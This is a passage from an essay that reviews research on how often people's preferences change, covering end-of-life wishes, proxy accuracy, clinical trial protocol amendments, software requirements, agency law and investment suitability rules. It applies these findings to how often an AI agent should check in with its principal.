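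The researchers measured the steadiness of a person's answers by how often they matched that person's most common answer to the same pair. To measure the steadiness of the rule, they fitted a separate statistical model to each session, which predicted the person's choices from the patients' features. They then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random pairs, and calculated

(observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance).

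If the two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.6. Splitting the participants at the median on each measure produced four groups.

| | Steadier rule | Less steady rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people, who started with fairly simple rules and simplified them further | 49 people, who started with more complex rules and also simplified them |
| Less steady answers | 55 people, who kept using many features in much the same way | 153 people, who used many features and kept changing how much each one counted |

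The 55 people with unsteady answers but a steady rule are the most useful for an agent to know about. They contradicted themselves fairly often but showed little sign that what they cared about had changed, so an agent that amended its brief after each contradiction would serve them badly.

However, the two measures are not fully independent. A model fitted to 60 answers will pick up some of the randomness in them, so a person who answers erratically will seem to have a different rule each time even if the rule never changes. This may partly explain why the two scores were strongly correlated, at 0.65. The models also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which is better evidence of real change because random error alone would not produce this trend. The trend was weak, however, with a correlation of −0.12.

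Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each participant's choices, and it was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people who were unsteady in both respects than for the 147 who were steady in both. For those 153, a model trained on one session also became less accurate over later choices, and the decline was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. The sessions were about two days apart on average, so accuracy was already falling within about a week.

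The exact figures may not apply to other tasks, because the participants were members of the public deciding about imaginary patients, and only 404 of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks completed at least three sessions. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

An agent can use the rate of reversal to estimate how much a contrary answer should count. Suppose it knows its principal's usual answer, and there is a 5% chance that she has really changed her mind since last month. Her answers depart from her current view 20% of the time on a hard question and 6% of the time on an easy one. If she now gives the opposite of her usual answer on separate days, Bayes' rule gives the following chances that she has changed her mind.

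| Contrary answers in a row | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 45% |
| 2 | 46% | 93% |
| 3 | 77% | over 99% |

After one contrary answer to a hard question, the agent should therefore ask again before it cancels anything expensive. After two contrary answers to an easy question, it has little reason to doubt her. This calculation assumes that errors on different days are unrelated, but fear after a crash may affect every answer for months. Three answers given in fear may be little better evidence than one, so asking for her reasons is then more useful than repeating the question.

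### Whether people can foresee their own changes

If people could predict how their preferences would change, they could write the changes into the brief. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of personality, values and preferences in more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said they had changed a lot in the past but expected to change little in the future. The researchers called this the end of history illusion. The Scientist's *Metamorphosis Complete* reports Quoidbach's explanation that people regard the present as a "watershed moment" at which they have become who they will always be. They may therefore give too much weight to what they want now.

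The "end of history illusion" is an illusion only if people really change more than they predict, and the original studies relied on memory to measure change. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the case would be stronger with data on actual change. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, they would report more past change than they predict for the future even if their predictions were accurate.

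Another objection is that some people are right to expect a plateau. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, participants aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years, but did not expect either trait to change in the next ten. These answers roughly match a meta-analysis in which openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. The young adults may have known how people usually develop.

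Newer evidence does not rely on memory. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents thought that the five main personality traits, which include extraversion and openness, changed less than nearly everything else on the list. The researchers then analysed eight panels covering 166,971 people in four countries. Average changes in the five traits were comparable to, and often larger than, changes in life satisfaction, self-esteem, income and self-rated health.

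So people seem to underestimate change in personality, at least relative to other things. But Wright and colleagues asked about people in general, and someone who is wrong about the average person could still be right about herself. Their results also concern whole lifetimes, so they are more relevant to the saver than to the chemist.

A related error is projection bias, which the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin described in 2003 as a tendency to overestimate how far one's present preferences will persist. In their model, a person who is now in state s′ predicts that an outcome c in a future state s will be worth

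(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′),

where u is what the outcome is really worth to her in each state. If α is zero, her forecast is correct. If α is one, she assumes that she will feel exactly as she does now.

Suppose the saver, when calm, rates keeping his shares at +10, but would rate it at −30 in the middle of a crash. With α at one half, he predicts from his calm state that he will rate it at −10. He expects a crash to feel only a third as bad as it will, so he can sincerely sign his acceptance of losses and still be unable to bear them. During the crash, he makes the opposite mistake, predicting that he will rate keeping his shares at −10 once markets are calm again, when he will actually rate it at +10. He is therefore likely to overstate how long his preferences will last, both in his original brief and in the amendment he sends in a panic.

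A principal's assurance that she will not change her mind is therefore weak evidence about how often to check in. If the agent took it literally, it would set λ to zero and, under the square-root formula, never ask her again. The agent would do better to start from the rate at which similar people have changed their minds and adjust it as it learns about her.

When the saver writes his brief, the agent could also ask what he remembers doing the last time his investments fell sharply, instead of asking him to imagine how he would react next time. It should store each answer with its date, his reasons and the state of the market. If he asks after a crash to move everything into cash permanently, it could carry out the sale and schedule a date to ask whether he still wants the move to be permanent.

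## Patients' recorded wishes about their care

An advance directive is a document in which someone sets out what medical care she wants in case she can no longer decide for herself. She may refuse particular treatments, such as resuscitation, or appoint a proxy to decide for her. Unlike answers to a survey about risk or imaginary kidney patients, a directive can commit her to something, because other people may act on it years later. Once she has lost the ability to decide, nobody can check whether she still wants what she signed, so doctors who follow the directive rely on the stationarity assumption.

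Dutch doctors must follow a directive, although they may judge a treatment futile, while in Sweden directives are not binding. In the United States, the Arkansas health policy centre ACHI (2020) distinguishes directives from the POLST form, a medical order that a person with an advanced illness completes with that illness in mind and a physician signs. Staff may be more likely to honour a POLST form than a directive. An AI agent's brief is closer to the POLST form, because the agent acts on it from the first day.

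Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether her directive still suits her, so they repeat their questions to people who can still answer.

### A review that found frequent change

In *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025) reviewed 25 such studies, with 5,711 patients. Most had cancer, heart failure or kidney failure. Depending on the study, researchers asked patients about broad goals, such as living longer or living comfortably, about specific treatments, or about where they wanted to die. They asked between two and seven times, over periods ranging from a single visit to six years.

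In 10 of the 25 studies, at least half of the patients changed a goal or preference. Broad goals were no steadier than preferences about particular treatments, so writing a brief in general terms may not make it last longer.

Murali and colleagues then compared the 15 good-quality studies. For each additional assessment, the share of people whose preferences changed was about 7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2 to 12), but they found no association between this share and the length of follow-up. They conclude that these preferences are highly dynamic and that infrequent assessments miss much of the change.

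There is a less dramatic explanation. The review counts a patient as unstable if she changed at least once, so every extra interview gives her another chance to be counted. Suppose that a patient's real view never changes, but that each time she answers a yes-or-no question she departs from it with probability e. The chance that her n answers do not all agree is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ − eⁿ.

If e is 10%, this is 18% for two answers, 34% for four and 52% for seven. The average rise is about 7 points per assessment, the same as in the review, although nobody in the example has changed her mind. The length of the study would make no difference either, whereas if goals changed at a steady rate, longer studies should find more patients whose goals had changed.

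The match could be a coincidence. Murali and colleagues call their regression exploratory, because it compares only 15 studies and considers one factor at a time. One of those studies assessed patients twice over six years and found that fewer than a quarter had changed, which may have flattened the trend considerably. Even so, the confidence interval for follow-up includes an increase of about 8 points a year. In a study of older adults, judgements did become less stable as the gap between interviews grew, according to the US government summary *Elderly people's decisions about end-of-life medical treatment may change over time*.

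Repeated interviews with the same patients avoid some of the problems of comparing different studies. Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, in *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, followed 104 people with a life expectancy of six months or less. After a month, 81% gave the same answer, but 32% changed at least once over up to three follow-ups. If each answer had an independent chance e of departing from a fixed preference, an e of about 11% would make two answers differ for 19% of patients and four answers fail to match for 36%. The observed 32% is slightly lower, but not everyone gave four answers, so random departures alone could explain the result.

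The same may be true of more striking figures from Duke-NUS, the Singapore medical school where Murali and colleagues work. Of 200 patients with advanced heart failure, interviewed every four months for two years, 64% changed their preferred type of care at least once and 66% changed their preferred place of death. If every patient had a settled preference but gave a different answer one time in seven, about 66% would still appear to change at least once over seven interviews.

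### What the changes followed

Some of the changes followed events in patients' lives, so random error can't be the whole explanation. Murali and colleagues found that the main drivers were health, mood and understanding of the prognosis. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital tended to switch towards wanting to die at home, while in another, those in poorer health tended to switch towards wanting to die in an institution. Patients who felt hopeless moved towards preferring quality of life over length of life. Those who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment. None of the studies that looked at age or gender found an association with change.

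Few of these are clearly changes of goal. A patient whose health declines might always have wanted comfort rather than treatment at that stage, and her directive could have said so. A patient who learns that her illness is incurable has new information, and a low mood may pass. Murali and colleagues mention a separate study that asked terminally ill patients every 12 hours about their will to live. It fluctuated with their health and emotions, so an instruction given one evening might be out of date by the next morning.

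Writing wishes down doesn't seem to make them more stable. In three randomised trials, planning sessions between assessments had no significant effect on whether patients' wishes changed. The physicians' magazine I.M. Matters (2012) describes an American study in which nearly half the patients, including some whose health was stable, expressed inconsistent wishes over two years. Patients with an advance directive were just as likely to change their wishes as those without one.

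### Evidence that wishes last

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* (Gomes, Calanzani and colleagues, 2013) covered 210 studies and reported that about 80% of patients kept the same preference as their illness progressed. Murali and colleagues object that these earlier reviews drew on studies with only two assessments, a short time apart.

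*Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) describes 85 older people in Granada who decided whether they would want treatment in six imagined illnesses. Eighteen months later, 86% had not changed their preferences.

The two reviews disagree partly because they counted different things. Auriemma and colleagues combined studies that reported the share of stable people with studies that reported the share of stable preferences. If people answer six questions and have an independent 90% chance of keeping each answer, 90% of preferences are stable, but only 53% of people keep all six. Murali and colleagues counted people, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. The two reviews could therefore give very different impressions of the same patients.

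*Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) is the largest study supporting the view that these wishes stay stable. It followed 5,726 people in the Netherlands who already had a directive, sending them a questionnaire every eighteen months for six years. Most belonged to an association that campaigns for a self-chosen end of life. The rest belonged to a Christian patients' association whose "wish-to-live statement" asks for proper care and rules out any act meant to end life.

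Among people who had been through an event such as an illness or a death in the family, only 0.4–1.6% said in any one questionnaire that their preferences had changed. Another 1.1–1.9% were unsure. The two associations attract people with nearly opposite convictions, but the results were almost the same in both.

However, the study asked people who reported an event whether it had changed their views, rather than comparing their answers over time. Someone who has forgotten what she used to think will say no, and Van Wijmen and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate stability. In the first association, 6.3–10.1% of the same group had amended their directive or written a new one since the last questionnaire, several times as many as said they had changed their minds. Some may only have clarified the wording, or replaced an old form when the association published a new version.

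Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different*, interviewed 52 mostly older Swedes who were not known to be near death. Each chose and ranked the ten most important cards from a deck of 37, which carried statements such as "to be free of pain", and could add their own statements. They repeated this 5.5 to 12 months later. Typically 60% of a person's first ten choices recurred in the second ten, but the figure ranged from 20% to 80%. Two random picks of ten cards would share about 27%, so the choices were far from arbitrary, though not very stable. Changes in how people rated their own health did not explain whose choices changed most.

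People's reasons changed less than their choices. One participant left out pain at the first interview because she thought a doctor she trusted would deal with it. At the second interview, she listed pain separately. Another dropped the card about funeral arrangements because she had already made them. An agent that stored only their card choices would have recorded two changes of mind, although the first woman had divided the same concern differently and the second had finished a task.

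### Why the studies disagree

The closest evidence to the widow's case is from South London. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 82 frail people, with a median age of 84, who had recently needed urgent care for an illness. Three times, twelve weeks apart, participants rated six aims from 0 to 4: living longer, better quality of life, independence, comfort, supporting those close to them and staying out of hospital. They also chose the most important aim.

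The ratings were mostly stable. For five of the aims, at least 80% of people never changed their rating by more than one point, although for living longer the figure was 61%. But 82% changed their choice of the most important aim at least once. The same people therefore look steady or unsteady depending on whether they are asked to rate each aim or choose the most important one. Someone who cares a great deal about both independence and her family may put either first on a given day, without caring any less about the other.

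The table shows how much these differences matter. Its last column gives the monthly rate of change, λ, that each result would imply if every different answer reflected a lasting change of mind.

| Study | People | Question | Different answer | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Wijmen and colleagues | Dutch directive holders after a life event | Whether the event changed their views, every 18 months | 0.4–1.6% | Under 0.001 |
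| van Wijmen and colleagues | The same, in one association | Whether they had amended or added a directive | 6–10% | 0.004–0.006 |
| *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* | Older people in Granada | Treatment in six imagined illnesses, 18 months apart | 14% | 0.008 |
| Duke-NUS | Heart failure patients | Type of care, every 4 months for 2 years | 64% at least once | 0.04 |
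| Jabbarian and colleagues | Patients with advanced cancer | Longer life or comfort, a month apart | 19% | 0.2 |
| Etkind and colleagues | Frail people after acute illness | Most important of six aims, 12 weeks apart | 66% | 0.4 |

Under the square-root formula, an agent whose work is worth $1,000 a month would check in about every seven months at the lowest of these rates and every eleven days at the highest. Neither figure is a good guide. The lowest rate comes from committed people judging their own consistency, in a country where only 7% of the population has a directive. The highest rate comes from forcing people to choose between things they value almost equally.

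How stable people's wishes appear probably depends more on the wording of the question and the number of times researchers asked it than on how ill the participants were. Auriemma and colleagues found that seriously ill patients' wishes were more stable than those of older people without a serious illness. Murali and colleagues studied only the seriously ill, so their review can't show that illness makes people change their wishes more often.

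### How well proxies predict

When a patient can't answer, her proxy or next of kin has to work out what she would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that nobody can directly test how accurate these judgments are, because there is no way to learn what patients want while they are incapacitated. Researchers instead give the patient and the proxy the same imagined scenarios and ask the proxy to predict the patient's answers.

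*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, with 2,595 pairs, and found that proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin. The evidence is mixed on whether earlier conversations about the patient's wishes help. They did not help in the 2006 paper, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reports a median agreement of 71%, includes two studies in which proxies who had heard the patient discuss her wishes or values predicted better.

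Patients' inconsistency explains only part of their proxies' error. If patients depart from their settled views 11% of the time, as the figures from Jabbarian and colleagues suggest, even a proxy who knew those views perfectly would get 11% of the answers wrong. The proxies in the 2006 review got 32% wrong.

High agreement can also be misleading. A study of stroke decisions that shares the review's main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found 96% agreement on whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But nearly everyone wanted it, so random guesses in the same proportions would have agreed 95% of the time. On the scale used for the kidney study, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the proxies scored 0.18 overall and slightly below zero in the hardest scenario.

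Proxies often overestimate how well they know a patient's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. More than 80% thought they knew those wishes rather well or very well, but only 35–81% gave the exact answer, depending on the item. They did worst on how much their partner cared about choosing where to die, and 42% could not tell whether this was important to their partner. Even when a daughter is certain that her mother wants to stay at home, it is therefore better to ask the mother.

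Some researchers have proposed algorithms that predict what a patient would want. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had acted as proxies supported the idea, but they wanted to make the decision themselves.

### What an agent that arranges care can use

Murali and colleagues recommend that doctors stop relying on recorded wishes to match care to what a patient wants, and that planning instead prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise. Doctors often can't wait until then to ask, because the patient may be unable to speak, but the widow's agent can nearly always wait. When the care home offered a room, the agent could have described it to her and asked whether she wanted it, using last year's instruction only if she could not answer. If she later lost the ability to decide, the dispute over whether earlier or later wishes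 should bind would arise again.

Asking often can also mislead the agent. If it asked her every week whether she still wanted to live at home, and her answer departed from her settled view one time in ten, the chance of at least one contrary answer within a year would be over 99%. One such answer would not by itself justify giving up her house.

Her brief, to keep her at home as long as possible, also put one aim above all the others, and the order of aims changed most in the London study. Etkind and colleagues suggest asking what is important to a person rather than what is most important, unless the purpose is to detect subtle changes. A brief that listed her house, her independence and company separately, with her reasons for each, would probably have stayed accurate for longer. It would also have given the agent reason to consult her before refusing a room where she would have had company.

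No study establishes how often the agent should review that list. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) found that existing evidence leaves open how often to review wishes, and that research on people over 80 is scarce. More than half of the measurements it found concerned medical treatments, a small part of what this agent arranges.

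The London interviews suggest when to ask patients about their wishes again. Preferences tended to change when people came to see their health differently, which did not always happen when their health changed. One woman had strongly wished to stay at home, but came to prefer a care home once she recognised how much time she was spending in hospital. An agent that booked her appointments would have those hospital stays in its records, and could ask her about them after the second or third admission. Another good time to ask is after a bereavement, since after his wife died, one man gave less weight to supporting those close to him.

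The agent should also check that it recorded her wishes correctly. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records agreed with patients' expressed preferences only 30.2% of the time. Reading the brief back to her on the first day would catch such errors before her preferences have had time to change.

Most of the agent's daily decisions need less caution than a refusal of resuscitation does. If the patient asks for a different carer on Tuesday and wants the old one back on Friday, the agent can follow her latest request each time. Before she moves permanently into a care home, it could try to arrange a stay of a few weeks so that she can find out what living there is like while she still has a home to return to.

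## Long projects and delegations run by people

Changing the plan of a long project takes work and usually needs other people's agreement, whereas a patient can easily give a different answer at a second interview. Project records therefore probably contain fewer accidental changes than interviews do. Clinical trials keep the fullest records. Each trial has a protocol that sets out who may take part, what treatment they receive and what the researchers will measure. The sponsor is the principal, the protocol is the brief, and the hospitals that recruit and treat patients are the agents. After a trial is approved, the sponsor usually has to submit a formal amendment to change the protocol.

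### How often trials change their plans

*New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers 950 protocols and 2,188 amendments from sixteen drug companies and contract research organisations. It found that 76% of the protocols had at least one amendment, up from 57% in 2015, and that the average number of amendments had risen from 2.1 to 3.3. These are substantial amendments, which need approval and fresh consent from participants, according to *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* in the newsletter CenterWatch. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials reports that longer and more complex trials had more amendments in an earlier, larger set of protocols from the same Tufts University research centre.

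An amendment does not always involve a new goal. The Tufts researchers sort amendments by whether the sponsor could have avoided them. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) explains the categories. An amendment is completely avoidable if it corrects a flaw in the protocol, somewhat avoidable if it responds to poor recruitment or investigators' feedback, and unavoidable if it follows new evidence or a change in manufacturing or regulation. Avoidable amendments therefore correspond roughly to a badly stated brief. Avoidable amendments made up a third of the total in 2011, nearly half in 2016 and 23% in the latest study, which covered the pandemic.

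The unavoidable amendments are harder to interpret. The reasons companies gave most often were requests from regulators and changes to the study strategy. A change of strategy could mean that the company has a new goal, such as seeking approval for a different group of patients, or that it is responding to a rival's results while pursuing the same goal. The published categories do not separate the two.

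Mott and colleagues examined 100 publicly funded British trials in more detail. Ninety of them changed their methods after ethical approval. The researchers counted 846 changes, 41% of which only clarified the existing text. They could work out the timing of 754 changes.

| Time since ethical approval | Changes | Changes per month, all trials together |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 192 | 32 |
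| Months 7 to 12 | 151 | 25 |
| After the first year, until publication | 411 | About 6 |

The last figure assumes that methods can change until publication, which came seven years after approval on average. The last part of that time is spent writing up the results, so the real contrast is somewhat smaller. But if most changes came from goals that shifted at a steady rate, they would not cluster at the beginning. The pattern suggests that plans changed because they failed when hospitals first tried to follow them, which is also how Mott and colleagues explain it. *Measuring the Incidence, Causes, and Repercussions of Protocol Amendments*, the 2011 Tufts study, found that sponsors had amended more than 40% of protocols even before the first patient's first visit.

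Some teams submit a plan they already know is incomplete. Joshi (2023), in *Common Clinical Trial Amendments, why they are submitted*, studied 242 amendments at one English hospital trust and interviewed eleven of its research staff. The most common reason for an amendment was to reach the recruitment target. The interviewees also described colleagues who rushed the first application, knowing they would have to amend it later. People who can amend a brief by sending a message have even less reason to get it right the first time. So an AI agent should probably check in more often in the first days of a task, when it is most likely to find mistakes in the brief, even if the principal's goals are no more likely to change then.

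Mott and colleagues also list the reasons researchers gave for changes. These can be roughly grouped by the apparent underlying cause of each change.

| What seems to lie behind the change | Examples | Share of stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A poor or untested first plan | Feedback from hospitals, slow recruitment, errors, wrong assumptions | 44% |
| New information or circumstances | Covid, new clinical guidance, new safety data | 25% |
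| A request from a committee or funder | Advice from the trial's oversight committee | 15% |
| Other practical reasons | Consistency with other changes, cost, early closure | 14% |
| Possibly a changed goal | A more suitable outcome, results that apply more widely | 2% |

On average, researchers changed a trial's methods about 0.1 times a month. If 2% of those changes involved a new goal, λ would be about 0.002 a month. The estimate is weak because researchers gave a reason for only 24% of the changes, and a change attributed to a funder's request could also have involved a new goal.

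### Trials that change their main question

A better measure of a trial's goal is its primary outcome, the result that researchers choose in advance as the main test of the treatment. If researchers switch a drug trial's primary outcome from survival to pain relief, the trial has a different aim, even if the patients and treatment stay the same. Researchers usually enter the primary outcome in a public registry, and some registries keep every earlier version of the entry.

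Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used those versions to follow 1,746 trials at German university hospitals. They counted a change as major if researchers added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome. Rewording a measurement or moving it from 24 to 48 hours counted as minor. Researchers made a major change in 4% of the trials between enrolling the first patient and the end of the trial. If the trials lasted two to three years, λ was between 0.001 and 0.002 a month, close to the estimate from the stated reasons in the British trials.

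More changes came later. In a random sample of 292 trials, Holst and colleagues also compared the registry with the published article, and found a major change at some point in 23%. Of the 161 sampled trials with any change, major or minor, only two had articles that mentioned it. Researchers know the results by the time they write the article, and some may promote an outcome that turned out well. Changes that first appear in the article are therefore poor evidence of what anyone wanted during the work. Scoring an agent by its principal's final preferences has a similar problem, since the goal can adapt to whatever the project found.

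The lower rate is not a safe estimate for AI agents either. Trial rules discourage changes to the primary outcome because researchers might choose one that makes their results look better, and amendments are expensive. Mott and colleagues cite American estimates from 2016 of $141,000 to $535,000 for the average cost of implementing an amendment. A sponsor will keep a slightly outdated goal rather than pay that. The chemist only has to send a message, so she would probably amend her brief for much smaller reasons. With λ between 0.001 and 0.002, the formula for the best check-in interval gives five to seven months in the $1,000 case. That result is better read as an upper limit.

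A trial's aim can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. *Adaptive design methods in clinical trials* describes how repeated changes to the entry criteria can leave a trial with a completely different target population from the one it started with. To speed up recruitment, a sponsor might raise the age limit, then admit milder cases, then allow patients to take a second medicine. The sponsor would approve each change and might still end up with results for the wrong patients. An agent that asks its principal to approve only the latest amendment could let her project drift in the same way, so at some check-ins it should show her the whole brief.

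### Changing requirements in software

Software developers work from requirements, which are written statements of what a program must do. A brief with many requirements is likely to change somewhere even if each one is fairly stable. If a brief has ten requirements, and each has an independent 20% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 89%. This is consistent with a survey covering 232 projects, cited in a University of Southern California presentation, in which over 78% of respondents had experienced some change in requirements. The long lists of requirements that agents receive will often go out of date in some detail, though the purpose behind a list may last for the whole project.

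A software project's requirements may change because customers' needs change, because developers come to understand the product better, or because their organisations change policy. Only a change in customers' needs could be a changed goal in the strict sense, and even that may come from a change in the market. A written requirement can also differ from the need behind it, so if a manager refuses changes to keep a project stable, the customer may end up with a program she no longer needs.

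Managers nevertheless have good reason to resist late changes, since changing finished software means more rework. NASA's *Software Requirements Volatility* sets limits on volatility that tighten as a project advances, from 40% at the critical design review to 20% at the system integration review and 10% at the test readiness review. Kulk and Verhoef (2008), in *Quantifying requirements volatility effects*, developed a mathematical model for recognising when volatility endangers a project. An AI agent could limit rework by first asking about the requirements that would be hardest to change later, and only then building anything that depends on them.

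### What the law expects of a human agent

American lawyers often begin with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that courts may follow, though it is not a statute. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces with examples, gives an agent authority to do what the principal has asked for or implied, and anything necessary or incidental to her objectives. A driver asked to take a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house.

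A human agent's authority depends on how he reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives "when the agent determines how to act". He must take into account any circumstances he has notice of by then, so he has to reinterpret an old instruction each time he relies on it.

Under section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so that he should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent to his acting for her, even if she has told him nothing. She can also revoke his authority under section 3.10, but the revocation takes effect only when he has notice of it.

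Suppose the chemist employs a human assistant instead of an AI system. In January she authorises him in writing to order batches of the cheapest electrolyte until June, and on 10 April he is about to order the third. If she has begun to care more about fires but has given no sign of it, he still has authority, and she has to pay for a batch she doesn't want. If he has read a news story about a battery fire elsewhere, he probably still has authority, since the story is little evidence of her wishes, though a careful assistant might ask her.

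But suppose he has seen a memo in which she promises her board that the company will never use a flammable electrolyte. He should conclude that she would not agree to the order, so he no longer has authority to place it, even though nobody has withdrawn the January letter. If he places it anyway, the laboratory may still be able to hold her to the contract, because it had no reason to doubt him. She could then try to recover the money from him, since an agent has a duty to act only within his authority.

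In effect, the law lets the agent assume that the principal's preferences are fixed until he has good evidence that they are not. She bears the losses from changes he could not have noticed, and he bears much of the losses from those he should have noticed. This gives both a reason to communicate but doesn't set a schedule for check-ins.

Section 3.09 also removes authority without granting any. The memo does not entitle the assistant to order a safer electrolyte at three times the price unless his principal's other instructions cover it. If they don't, he has to ask her, much as an AI agent should ask when it couldn't have worked out its principal's new wish from the brief.

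Long delegations also raise questions that the original instructions didn't cover. Open Casebook describes a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*, in which a lawyer who handled someone's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. The court held that he had no authority to sign it. The widow's agent, which fills in forms for her care, could easily come across a similar clause.

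People who want to bind themselves in advance may not be able to do so through an agent, because a principal can ordinarily revoke an agent's authority whatever the two agreed earlier (Section 3.10). The main exceptions protect someone else's interest, such as a lender's, rather than protecting the principal from himself. If the saver arranged for his agent to delay any sale for a week after a crash, he could panic, dismiss the agent and sell the shares himself. To make the delay effective, he would have to put the money somewhere that does not pay out for a week, whoever gives the order.

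### Powers that outlast capacity

Under section 3.08, ordinary authority ends when the principal loses the capacity to act for herself, which may be exactly when she most needs somebody to act for her. But the authority continues until the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found that she lacks capacity. If an infection left the widow confused for a few days, her agent could still act for her. The rule requires evidence of a lasting change, much as an agent should when a principal's preferences fluctuate.

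A durable power of attorney is a written document that keeps an agent's authority in force after the principal loses capacity, or starts it at that point. The principal chooses a person who can respond to events, so she doesn't have to foresee what she will need, as she would if she listed treatments in an advance directive.

The disadvantage is that she loses the means of correcting that person. Her answers at a check-in may no longer be reliable, and she may no longer have the legal capacity to revoke the power. Decisions then depend on the holder's judgement, and relatives who predict a patient's treatment choices are wrong about a third of the time. The law allows a durable power despite these risks because otherwise nobody may be able to pay the bills. It is therefore not evidence that an agent can safely go on for years without supervision.

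The widow could sensibly give her daughter a durable power of attorney and have the AI agent report to the daughter if the widow loses capacity. The agent could keep booking carers, while the daughter, who would have legal authority, decided whether to accept a room in a care home. Without the power of attorney, the agent might be left with a principal who could no longer give it instructions and nobody else who had the right to.

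### Investment mandates and reviews

Discretionary investment managers already do for their clients what the saver wants from his agent. They buy and sell without asking before each trade, often for many years. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) contains much of the detail about what they must know about a client. Britain kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU, and the details here come from the British text, *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*.

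Article 58 requires a written agreement, or mandate. For a managed portfolio, the mandate has to list the types of investments and transactions the manager may use, and any that the client forbids. These terms limit the manager's authority, and within those limits the manager still has to choose investments that suit the client.

Under Article 54, the manager has to find out enough about the client to judge whether each transaction meets the client's objectives and risk tolerance, whether the client could afford the losses, and whether the client has the experience to understand the risks. The answers help the manager tell whether a client who asks to sell has become less willing to take risks or less able to afford losses, which the client's message alone would not show. A client who loses his job, for example, is less able to afford losses, though his taste for risk may not have changed.

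Managers must also keep this information up to date, but they may rely on what a client has told them unless they know, or ought to know, that it is "manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete". Like section 3.09, this rule allows an agent to treat preferences as fixed until there is good evidence that they are not.

The rule on annual reviews applies only to firms that provide periodic suitability assessments. They must review the suitability of their recommendations at least once a year, and more often for riskier clients and products. A firm that manages a portfolio without making recommendations has a general duty to keep its information about the client current. It must also send the client periodic reports. ESMA, the EU's markets authority, said in an official answer in 2017 that reports to retail clients should explain how the investments meet the client's preferences and objectives.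 A client who reads this explanation may notice that the preferences and objectives it describes are no longer hers.

A year between reviews is longer than the two to four months that suited the example client in the robo-advising model, and longer than the three months between the emails Wealthfront sends its clients under an American rule. But regulators have to set one minimum for millions of people, and the duty to act on obvious changes applies between reviews.

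Another part of Article 54 protects retail clients from having their portfolios rearranged too readily. Before switching investments, the firm has to analyse the costs and be able to show that the benefits outweigh them. In the earlier example, adjusting the saver's portfolio to his higher risk aversion was worth about $490 a year. If his new attitude lasted only a month, the switch would be worth about $40, and the cost of trading could easily exceed that. The rule does not mention changes of mind, but to follow it the manager has to consider how long one is likely to last.

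Sometimes a review has to ask about a preference that the original brief left out. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1253* (2021) added clients' sustainability preferences to the EU's suitability rules. According to a recital that EU Monitor reproduces, firms could ask existing clients about these preferences at the next regular update of the suitability assessment, rather than contacting them all at once. That saved many check-ins, but a client who cared strongly about sustainability might have had to wait for her firm to ask.

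The rules also cover a client who has a representative, such as someone with power of attorney. The firm then assesses the representative's knowledge and experience, but it must use the client's objectives. A daughter who manages her mother's savings therefore cannot replace her mother's appetite for risk with her own.

### How much of this carries over to AI agents

All these institutions let people delegate work for years to agents who cannot predict how their principals will change. The agents need only limits on what they may do, a duty to notice obvious evidence of change, and some way for the principal to correct them. An AI agent could work under the same rules. It might follow them better than a person in one respect, because it could reread the whole brief and every later message before each order, which few human assistants would have the patience to do.

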